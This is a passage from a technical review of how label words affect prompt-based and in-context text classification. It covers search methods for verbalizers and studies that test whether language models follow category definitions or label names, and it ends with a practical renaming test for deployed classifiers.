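Gao and Gao describe in-context learning in their setting as retrieval, and they found no step that resembles fitting a rule. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian account, because a lookup could produce roughly the probabilities that an ideal learner would. One of their experiments suggests a simple form of inference, in which the networks learned during training when the examples were useful. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial labelling task. When copying a matching label always gave the right answer, the networks did not develop the switch that responds to repeated labels. When copying helped only if a label had repeated, the switch appeared in all four networks that learned the task.

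The R and P split also suggests a way to compare the accounts. Suppose a model infers from the prompt whether the task is the usual one or the flipped one, and the label is almost certain under either. A flipped margin of 0.35 nats then means the model gives the flipped task a probability of about 59%. More flipped demonstrations should raise this towards 100%, so the flipped margin would rise to match the natural one and P would fall to zero. If meaning instead adds a constant amount to the score of a fitting word, P should stay the same however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

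Gao and Gao calculated R and P only for prompts with twelve demonstrations, so we can't tell from their data which of these possibilities is right. Kossen and colleagues found that some uncertainty remained in their flipped-label tests, which favours a lasting effect of meaning, but the amount of uncertainty varied with the model and the task.

### Prompts that fit two rules

The circuit experiments don't show how a label word selects between two rules, because each prompt had only one intended concept. The closest evidence comes from Bakalova and colleagues, who asked Gemma-2 2B for the past tense of verbs. In seven of the ten examples, the verb was one like "put", whose past tense is the same word, so the example fit both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". The model was still right 95% of the time. When the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, accuracy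 fell to 56%, and most of the errors were copies. Further tests showed that the three clear examples determined the answer, but only if the model had processed them together with the ambiguous ones. These prompts had no class names, and three of the examples did separate the rules, so the study doesn't show what a label word does when every example is ambiguous.

Si and colleagues' result for "short" and "long" could have arisen in two ways. One possible explanation, which would involve R, is that the words led the model to treat length as the relevant property and match new reviews to the demonstrations by length. The other, which would involve only P, is that the words acted directly, because "short" fits a short review whatever the demonstrations contain.

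Flipping the labels in the ambiguous prompt would help separate these explanations. Suppose the short, favourable reviews are labelled "long" and the long complaints are labelled "short". For a new short complaint, sentiment and the direct meaning of the word both lead to the answer "short". A model would answer "long" only if it matched reviews by length and followed the demonstrations. If models answered "long" for well over half of such reviews, the label words must have changed which property the models used. A lower share would be inconclusive, since the direct effect of meaning could hide the change.

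Researchers could then use Gao and Gao's methods to find where the change happens. They could run the same ambiguous reviews with "foo" and "bar" and then with "short" and "long", and copy the label tokens' keys from the second prompt into the first. If the answers shifted from sentiment to length, the label words would have changed what the model stores about each demonstration. If they didn't, the words might have their effect later, when the model works out the new review's class or chooses its answer.

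## How are label words chosen, by hand and by search?

Every method of choosing label words is meant to find words that the model already links to each class, usually using only a few labelled examples. Most come from work on masked models such as RoBERTa, where the label word fills a blank. They don't account for the label words that follow each demonstration in an in-context prompt.

### Words picked by hand

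The simplest method is to think of a word for each class. Schick, Schmid and Schütze point out in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) that this takes knowledge of both the task and the model. The designer has to express each class in one word, which the model has to understand well and have as a single token in its vocabulary. Thaminkaew and colleagues couldn't use hand-picked words on Tagalog shop reviews because an obvious label, "napakasama" ("very bad"), is more than one token in the Tagalog model they used.

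Picking words also takes more work when there are many similar classes. One dataset in *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) has 66 entity types, with separate classes for authors and directors.

### Searching one class at a time

Schick and colleagues searched for label words automatically, using 50 labelled examples. They searched for each class's word separately, by finding the word that best distinguishes that class, such as science questions, from all others. Trying every verbalizer and keeping the one that makes the correct labels most probable would be infeasible, because with 50,000 tokens and ten classes there are about 10⁴⁷ verbalizers.

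The usual measure for such a yes-or-no problem is cross-entropy. It adds −log p for each science question and −log(1 − p) for each non-science question, where p is the candidate word's probability in the blank. Any single word has a small p, so the second term is almost zero and the non-science questions barely affect the total. On Yahoo questions about ten topics, this measure selected words such as "the", "Your" and "reader" for every topic.

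Schick and colleagues compare odds instead. In the equivalent form given by Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Topic Classification with Verbalizers*, the score of word w for class y is

score(w, y) = mean over texts in y of log [ p(w | x) / (1 − p(w | x)) ] − mean over all other texts of log [ p(w | x) / (1 − p(w | x)) ]

The next table compares two candidates for the science class, using invented probabilities and giving the two groups of questions equal weight.

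| Word | p on science questions | p on other questions | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Likelihood-ratio score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 0 |
| scientists | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

Cross-entropy selects "the", which says nothing about the topic. The likelihood ratio selects "scientists", whose odds are 20 times higher on science questions.

The ratio does not depend on how probable a word is overall, so it can also select rare tokens such as "PLoS" and "phylogen". To prevent this, Schick and colleagues first limit the candidates to 10,000 frequent words from the task's unlabelled texts. For each class, they then keep the 1,000 words with the highest likelihood on that class's examples. With five examples per topic, the search found "scientists" and "Physics" for science, and "Linux", "hardware" and "software" for computers. For business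 it found "estate", "property" and "finance", perhaps because some of the five business questions were about property.

Schick and colleagues show that the original criterion compares the correct label word with the highest-scoring of the other label words on each text, while the likelihood ratio compares it with their average. Searching for each word separately with the likelihood ratio could therefore give two similar classes words that don't separate them well.

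On MNLI sentence pairs, the search found "but", "yet" and "whereas" for contradiction. For implication, it found "Yes" and "Sure", but also "Register" and "Computer". The words it found for neutral pairs, such as "she", "he" and "god", made no sense. The table shows accuracy after training on the 50 labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled texts.

| Label words | Restaurant stars | News topics | Yahoo topics | MNLI | Average |
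|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.3% | 83.4% | 47.0% | 49.2% | 57.2% |
| Searched | 55.9% | 84.2% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Picked by hand | 60.0% | 86.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

On average, the search closed about three quarters of the gap between random and hand-picked words. The news topics are a weak test of word choice, because even random words came within 3 points of the best result.

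### Testing combinations of words

Gao and colleagues search for words that work well together. For each class, they start with the untuned model and keep the words, usually 100, to which it gives the highest probability in the blank across the class's 16 examples. They then test combinations of one word from each class on the training examples and keep the 100 most accurate combinations. With two classes there are 10,000 combinations, but accuracy on 32 examples can take only 33 values, so many combinations must tie. They fine-tune the model once with each of the remaining 100 and choose between them by comparing the results on another 32 labelled examples.

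For film reviews, the top three positive/negative pairs were "irresistible/pathetic", "wonderful/bad" and "delicious/bad". On a five-point scale, the best set had "hilarious" for neutral reviews and "better" for negative ones. The choices for sentence-pair tasks were stranger. In SNLI, the top set was "Alright" for implication, "Watch" for neutral and "Except" for contradiction, and the next had "Hi" for implication. "Except" could plausibly introduce a contradicting sentence, but Gao and colleagues say it is unclear why the model picks such words and why they sometimes work.

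| Task | Picked by hand | Searched |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Paraphrases (F1) | 74.5 | 77.2 |

On the last three tasks, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the hand-picked result over five draws of the data, so neither method is clearly better. The search also relied on manual choices. For question types, likelihood alone gave poor candidates, so Gao and colleagues kept only the nearest neighbours of the words they had picked by hand.

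*Evolutionary Verbalizer Search for Prompt-based Few Shot Text Classification* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches for label words without updating any weights. It starts with 30 verbalizers, each with 100 words per class, and repeatedly recombines and alters the most accurate ones on a small labelled set. After fine-tuning, the verbalizers it found did worse than plain class names on all five datasets with one example per class, but better on all five with eight. With one example for each of four news topics, accuracy can take only five values, which is too few to rank hundreds of verbalizers.

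### Several words for each class

A single label word can waste information. In *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about speed and acceleration. If "science" is the only label word for the class, a high probability for "physics" is ignored. They therefore collect related words from knowledge bases and sentiment dictionaries. These lists are noisy; for example, the one for politics includes "aristotle".

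Hu and colleagues use 200 unlabelled texts to clean the lists. They remove words that the model gives a very low average probability. They also remove a word if its probability varies across the texts more like those of the other classes' names than like that of its own class's name. Finally, they divide each remaining word's probability by its average, which is a form of calibration. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy with no labelled examples, averaged over four templates.

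| Label words | News topics | Yahoo topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 75.1% | 45.4% | 86.4% |
| Class name, calibrated | 79.9% | 58.0% | 91.6% |
| Related words, uncleaned and uncalibrated | 55.5% | 42.4% | 90.3% |
| Related words, cleaned and calibrated | 84.8% | 61.6% | 91.6% |

On news topics, the raw lists of label words scored 20 points lower than the class names alone. On Yahoo topics, calibrating the class name accounted for 12.6 of the 16.2 points gained. On film reviews, the extra words gave no improvement beyond calibration.

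NPPrompt, introduced in *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners* (Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), chooses label words using only the model and the class names. It takes the words whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) are closest to the class name's. Its accuracy averaged 90.0% on four datasets, compared with 82.7% for hand-picked words. That result is probably too favourable, because the paper reports the best accuracy over different numbers of neighbouring words. Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues (2024), in *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification*, also object that Zhao and colleagues chose the template by its result on the test set.

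Nguyen and colleagues combined four templates instead of choosing one. With no labelled examples, using 15 neighbours per class name averaged 64.2% over five datasets, slightly below the 65.0% for class names alone. Their method, MaVEN, also learns how much weight to give each neighbour while fine-tuning the model. With 32 labelled examples in total, it averaged 78.3%, compared with 75.4% for class names. More than two thirds of this gain came from one private collection of French news articles.

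The words closest to a class name in embedding space are often variants of the name, such as "Sports", "sport" and "sporting". Thaminkaew and colleagues get more varied words by putting the class name followed by "and" in the template during the search, as in "It was business and ___." With four examples per class, the best words for business news included "money" and "profit". The same search without the name gave "to", "50" and "2020". Adding the name raised average macro-F1 across five datasets in five languages from 49.5 to 56.0 with four examples per class, but only from 62.8 to 64.2 with 32.

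### Vectors in place of words

A masked model scores a word by multiplying the word's output vector with h, the model's internal vector at the blank. A soft verbalizer replaces the word's vector with one that belongs to the class, v_y, and trains it along with the model:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(v_y · h)

The starting point of this vector matters a lot. Cui and colleagues started from random numbers and, with one example per news topic, reached 49.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for hand-picked words. Hu and colleagues started from the class name's embedding and reached 80.0%, the same as with the class name itself. Their setups differ in other ways, but four examples provide little information for training a vector, so most of Hu and colleagues' accuracy probably comes from the class name.

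Cui and colleagues propose a prototypical verbalizer, which represents each class by a central point, or prototype. They convert h to a vector of 128 numbers and train the conversion so that texts from the same class lie close together around the class's prototype. A new text gets the class of the most similar prototype. The table shows their accuracy averaged over three topic datasets and the one with 66 entity types.

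| Examples per class | Picked by hand | Searched (likelihood ratio) | Soft, random start | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 37.5% | 39.2% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 73.6% | 64.6% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| 16 | 75.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 76.6% |

Hand-picked words were far more accurate than prototypes with one example per class, but prototypes were ahead with 16. Almost all of that lead comes from the Yahoo topics, where accuracy with hand-picked words fell from 64.1% with eight examples per class to 58.8% with 16. Each figure averages only three runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

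The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues shows a similar trend for searched words. With 32 labelled Yahoo questions, searched words reached 50.1% and class names 61.8%. Half of the 32 went to validation, which left fewer than two training examples for each of the ten topics. With 128 questions, searched words reached 67.4% and class names 66.7%. Using more words per class also helped the search when data were scarce. On Yahoo, 50 words per class with 32 examples did about as well as three words with 64. Schick and colleagues had found that the number of words hardly mattered, possibly because their training on unlabelled texts made up for a poor choice of words.

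### Why search can't supply the missing hint

In the opening prompt, sorting by sentiment and sorting by length put the same reviews in each class. The likelihood-ratio score depends on the task only through this grouping, so each word's score is the same for both tasks. The extra labelled examples in Gao and colleagues' search wouldn't help distinguish the tasks if they came from the same source as the prompt's reviews.

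The search would still return some words, but the template and the model's existing associations would determine which. If a film review is followed by the template "It was ___.", the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" probably differ more between the two classes than those of "short" and "long". A designer who wanted the model to classify by length would get sentiment words, which support the rule that GPT-3 already followed in the tests by Si and colleagues. With the template "The length of this review is ___.", the search might return "short" and "long", but the designer would have supplied the hint through the template. None of these studies ran a search on examples that fit two tasks, so this conclusion is an inference from how the scores work.

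Methods that start from a class name keep the designer's hint. For example, a knowledge base could add "brief" to "short" and "lengthy" to "long". The designer should still read the lists, because opposites occur in similar contexts and "long" may be among the nearest neighbours of "short".

Words found by search can also reveal a problem with the examples. If the search returned "brief" and "lengthy" for a sentiment task, the designer would know that length and sentiment coincide in the data. Learned vectors are harder to check this way because they may not correspond to any real word, as Thaminkaew and colleagues note. Cui and colleagues did list the words most similar to their prototypes. With one example per class, the sports prototype was closest to team names such as "Steelers" and "Knicks", and with 16 the list included "ball", "baseball" and "Sports". Such a list shows what the vector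 has learned from the examples. But a vector that starts from random numbers doesn't give the model any hint of what the designer meant, and people can't type vectors into an ordinary text prompt.

### What works without access to the weights

The methods need different kinds of access to the model. The table covers only the choice of label words or vectors, but most of the studies then fine-tuned the model, which always requires its weights.

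| Method | Needed from the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Picking by hand | Nothing | Knowledge of the task and the model |
| Likelihood-ratio or evolutionary search | Probabilities of thousands of tokens | Labelled examples |
| Gao and colleagues' search | Probabilities, then weights for the final comparison | Labelled examples |
| Knowledge base with cleaning | Probabilities of the listed words | Class names and unlabelled texts |
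| Embedding neighbours | Embeddings, which are part of the weights | Class names |
| Class name plus "and" | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Class names and labelled examples |
| Soft or prototypical verbalizer | Internal vectors, and usually weights | Labelled examples |

A user who can see only a model's text output can still choose label words by hand or ask a language model to suggest some. They can then test a few verbalizers on labelled examples that aren't in the prompt and count the correct answers. If the interface also returns the label words' probabilities, they can compare verbalizers that tie on accuracy by the average margin between the correct label word and the others.

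Researchers with full access to a model often pick words by hand too. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses pairs such as "Yes/No", "True/False" and "Correct/Wrong" with Llama-3.1-8B, after checking that each word is a single token. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses "yes" and "no". *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without examples, takes its class names from an earlier collection and doesn't adapt them to any model, so that every model gets the same descriptions.

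Language models now supply candidate words for automatic selection. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, ask one to suggest words for three kinds of online comment. They keep the words whose embeddings are most similar to the class name, and then those whose similarity differs most between the classes. This method uses no labelled examples, so it depends on the names the designer gave the classes.

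For models that write out their answers, the format can matter more than the words. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trained Mistral-7B to answer with single letters, full label names or a list in JSON, a structured data format. On a dataset with one label per text, the F1 score was 0.753 with letters, 0.785 with names and 0.850 with the list. On a dataset where texts could have several labels, the scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838. Each score comes from a single run, so the small advantage of names over letters could be chance, but the list's gain on the second dataset is too large to dismiss as chance.

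## Do label names still matter when the prompt defines its categories?

People now often classify texts with an instruction-tuned model and no demonstrations. The prompt names and defines each category, and the model answers with one of the names. Its answers may follow what it already associates with a name instead of the definition, even though the name is only supposed to identify the category.

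### A protest of one

If a student stood alone outside parliament with a placard against a new law, most people would call it a protest, but it may not count as one in a research dataset. The dataset's codebook (the document that defines the categories for annotators) can define "protest" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compare four codebooks that researchers use to record events from news reports.

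| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes, no size limit |
| Protesters use violence | Yes | No | Separate subclass | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | Separate subclass | Not recorded |

If the prompt contains ACLED's definition, the model should not label the student's action a protest. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of the word will get this report wrong, but its overall accuracy may still be high. If 50 of 1,000 reports fit the everyday meaning but not the definition, the model can get all 50 wrong and still score 95% by labeling the other 950 correctly.

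### Changing the definition and keeping the name

Recent models respond to the definition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. They had each model label the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing their rules.

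Switching to a competing definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels on average as rewording did. Replacing the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of protest with its 2024 one lowered the share of texts that the models labeled as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

These figures show that the definition affects the models' labels, but not that the models apply it correctly, because a label can change and still be wrong. Rewording ACLED's definition also changed the labels, on 6.2% of the texts with Gemma and 16.5% with Sonnet, though some of Sonnet's changes may be random variation between runs.

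### Moving definitions to other names

Researchers can test whether a model follows a category's definition or its name by making the two disagree. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, did this with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with generic ones such as "LABEL_1", and when they attached the original names to the wrong definitions. The models also struggled to follow a simple rule that excluded a category if the document mentioned an elephant.

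Individual errors also suggest that a label's name can override its definition. In a set of US protest reports, Mistral-7B labelled a text "rally", a word that appeared in its first sentence, although the text fitted the definition of a demonstration. The model also put support for education funding under a welfare category whose definition explicitly excludes education.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often Mistral-7B follows a definition when it is listed under another category's name. They gave every definition in a codebook the name of a different category, in ten arrangements, and tested 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. If the definition of a march is now named "rally", a model that follows definitions should answer "rally" for a march. The last column below shows the calculated rate at which a randomly chosen name would match the moved definition.

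| Texts (number of categories) | Follows the moved definition | Keeps the original name | Gives another category | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 2.0% |

Mistral thus followed the moved definitions about as often as random choice would. On the Pakistani reports, most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original name, so the new arrangement disrupted the model's answers more than it redirected them. Llama-3.3-70B did better in a smaller test on those reports. It followed the moved definition on 24.5% of them and kept the original name on 45.0%.

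Fine-tuning on human labels made Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more accurate with the normal codebook, but when the definitions were moved to different names, the fine-tuned models kept the original names more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning rarely made them follow the definitions more. If a team revises a definition but keeps a model trained on its old labels, the model may therefore still apply the old definition.

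Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When every definition had moved to a different label but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 score against the new arrangement was about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70.

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, conclude that models generally follow the definitions in a prompt over what they learned in training. Their results for GPT-4 suggest the opposite on at least one task, the three-way choice between implication, contradiction and neither. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the true labels was 0.83 with the right definitions and averaged 0.74 over the five other ways of matching definitions to labels. If the true labels stayed the same throughout, a model that followed the definitions perfectly would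 have averaged about −0.2 on balanced data, so GPT-4 must have kept the usual meanings of the names most of the time.

Moving a definition to another label name is a much harder test than narrowing the definition. ACLED's definition matches the everyday meaning of "protest" on most reports and only adds limits. A model could therefore apply those limits correctly and still fail to label a march a "rally". Casanova and colleagues also warn that models will confidently apply incorrect definitions when a prompt supplies them. No study appears to have tested a leading general-purpose model of 2026 on a codebook whose definitions were moved to other names.

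### When a neutral name does better

Decision models return probabilities instead of text. Developers use them to route support tickets and moderate content, giving each option a name and a definition. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested three of these models, including the commercial model Jev. In one task, "yes" meant a person should inspect a software agent's work and "no" meant nobody needed to. The researchers then swapped the two definitions. A model that follows the definitions should now return the other word, but one that follows the names returns the same word, which now means the opposite decision.

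Swapping the labels "yes" and "no" changed 32.5% of Jev's decisions and 76.9% of those made by Laya, an open model. Swapping 0 and 1 changed 2.1% and 6.5%, respectively. Random strings worked about as well as digits, so the models could use the definitions when the labels had no conventional meaning.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, compared two kinds of task. In an artificial ticket-routing task, only the definitions gave the rule. A rule might be to escalate a ticket when a customer on a certain plan asks for a refund. The options were named "escalate" and "hold", the same two names swapped, or A and B. The other tasks were familiar, such as classifying sentiment, where the usual names already identify the classes. The table shows accuracy measured against the definitions.

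| Model | Routing: own names | Routing: A/B | Routing: swapped | Familiar: own names | Familiar: A/B | Familiar: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 74.2% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 79.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% | 45.2% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

The title's claim that labels override definitions fits Laya's results on the familiar tasks. Removing the definitions left its accuracy about the same, at 85.6%, and swapping the names made it wrong on most inputs. But on the routing task, Laya and Mistral were right on more than 80% of the tickets even with swapped names, so the definitions determined most of their answers. The names "escalate" and "hold" lowered accuracy even with the correct definitions.

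Part of this loss resembles the label bias that calibration corrects. With the labels "escalate" and "hold", Laya gave 63% of tickets the same label it would give an empty ticket, compared with 52% for A and B. Dividing out this bias raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 78.1%. Telling the model to ignore the label names gained only 1.4 points.

VON is unaffected because its software sends the model only the definitions and uses the names to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues changed Laya's software to do the same. Laya's accuracy was then the same with all three sets of names, at 89.1% on the routing task and 80.7% on the familiar tasks. When they instead added the names to VON's input, its accuracy on the familiar tasks with swapped names fell to 22.8%. Neither change altered the model's weights, so the names in the input caused the effect. A developer who controls the software can therefore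 show people a meaningful name and keep it out of the model's input.

Most of these results come from comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With the names "escalate" and "hold", Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.9% on the routing task by this method, but 93.0% when it wrote out its answer. For written answers, replacing the names with A and B raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, but swapping the names still lowered it to 79.3%.

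Neutral letters can also fail. With A and B, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer on 98.6% of the tickets. It did much better with "alpha" and "beta", at 75.3%, so one pair of neutral names isn't enough to judge a model.

### Why many categories favour meaningful names

*Seeing the Unseen*, the study of illicit promotion, compared label names for categories that Mistral-7B-Instruct had to learn from demonstrations. The model classified posts and search results that might advertise drugs, gambling, forged documents and similar goods or services. In the two-class task, the labels were "benign" and "illicit", the same words swapped, or abstract symbols such as 0 and 1.

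With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the original words worked best. With 32 or more, the inverted and abstract labels did about as well or slightly better. With 32 demonstrations, removing the labels raised the share of harmless texts that the model flagged as illicit from 8% to 42%.

The original names beat the abstract labels at every number of demonstrations only in the task with 13 categories, probably because some of those categories have few examples or none. If 16 demonstrations are drawn at random and each category is equally likely, between three and four of the 13 will be missing on average. Without an example of the gambling category, a model can still label a casino advert "gambling", but nothing in the prompt links gambling to category 7.

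Defining every category in the prompt doesn't always make up for uninformative label names. Sun and colleagues also tested Laya on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, each with a definition. Replacing the names with letters lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Matching a text to one of many definitions and then returning the right letter may be too hard for a small model, or the definitions may not have made sense without the names.

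### Models that grade other models' answers

Developers also use language models to grade answers against a written rubric. The grades are often numbers, which have a conventional meaning too: a higher number usually means better work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rubrics but kept the descriptions, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. They converted the reversed scores back to the original scale and compared them with the model's normal scores. They also ran the normal rubric twice to see how often the model gave the same score.

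| Grader, on summaries | Same score in two normal runs | Same score after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |

The reversal accounts for a loss of about 4 points in gpt-5.4 and 17 in Gemma, although the two would look equally reliable without the repeated run. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 cases. The exception was gpt-5.4 on a benchmark of factual correctness. Most judgments stayed the same after the reversal, so the descriptions clearly had a strong influence, but the numbers also mattered.

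Changing the criterion itself can have little effect on a grader's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations and kept the answers the same. The grader reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. These figures may understate how well it followed the criteria, because some verdicts should stay the same. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a drug's dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives the wrong dose".

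### A renaming test for a classifier in use

Anyone who runs a classifier can test it by changing the names and keeping the definitions the same, word for word. For the protest classifier, the four versions might be:

| Version | Name for events that fit the definition | Name for all other events |
|---|---|---|
| Original | protest | not protest |
| Neutral | A | B |
| Synonym | demonstration | other event |
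| Swapped | not protest | protest |

The tester has to compare the definitions the model selects, not the words it returns, because "A" in the neutral version is the same decision as "protest" in the original. The tester should also run the original version twice, as Kim and colleagues did, and run the neutral version a second time with the letters swapped. Differences between versions matter only if they are larger than the differences between these repeated runs.

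The texts should include many borderline cases, such as lone protesters, strikes and crowds that smash windows. If the original and neutral versions agree on these cases, the name probably has little influence. Agreement on ordinary marches would be almost no evidence of this, because the name and the definition lead to the same answer. The tester should also check for label collapse, because it too can make the versions agree.

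When the original and neutral versions disagree, a small set of hand-labelled texts can show which is better. If the original version counts the student with the placard as a protest and the neutral version doesn't, the name has led the model to depart from ACLED's definition. If the neutral version makes more mistakes, the definition may leave out something that the name supplied, or the model may handle letters badly as labels. Trying other neutral names helps distinguish between these two explanations.

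If the synonym "demonstration" leads to the same errors as "protest", the shared meaning is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the cause may be how familiar the word is, or a slight difference in meaning. "Demonstration" suggests a crowd more strongly than "protest" does, so with that label the model might exclude the lone student for the wrong reason.

The swapped version is useful only as a stress test. If the model keeps selecting the same definitions after the swap, it is following them despite strongly contrary names, and if it keeps returning the same words, it is following the names. With more than two categories, many answers may fit neither pattern, as in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, which suggests confusion. Failing this test doesn't prove that the model will misapply a narrower definition, but it is a good reason to check borderline cases by hand.

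The model's reported confidence cannot replace this test. When Azizi and colleagues swapped the label names on familiar tasks, Laya tended to report higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed many of those errors.

A neutral name is safer when there are few categories and the prompt gives a complete definition that differs from the everyday meaning of the obvious word. ACLED's definition of protest meets all three conditions. A meaningful name is usually better when there are many categories or the definitions are brief, as long as its everyday meaning is the intended one. A more exact name, such as "nonviolent gathering of three or more", might combine the advantages of both, but none of these studies tested such names.
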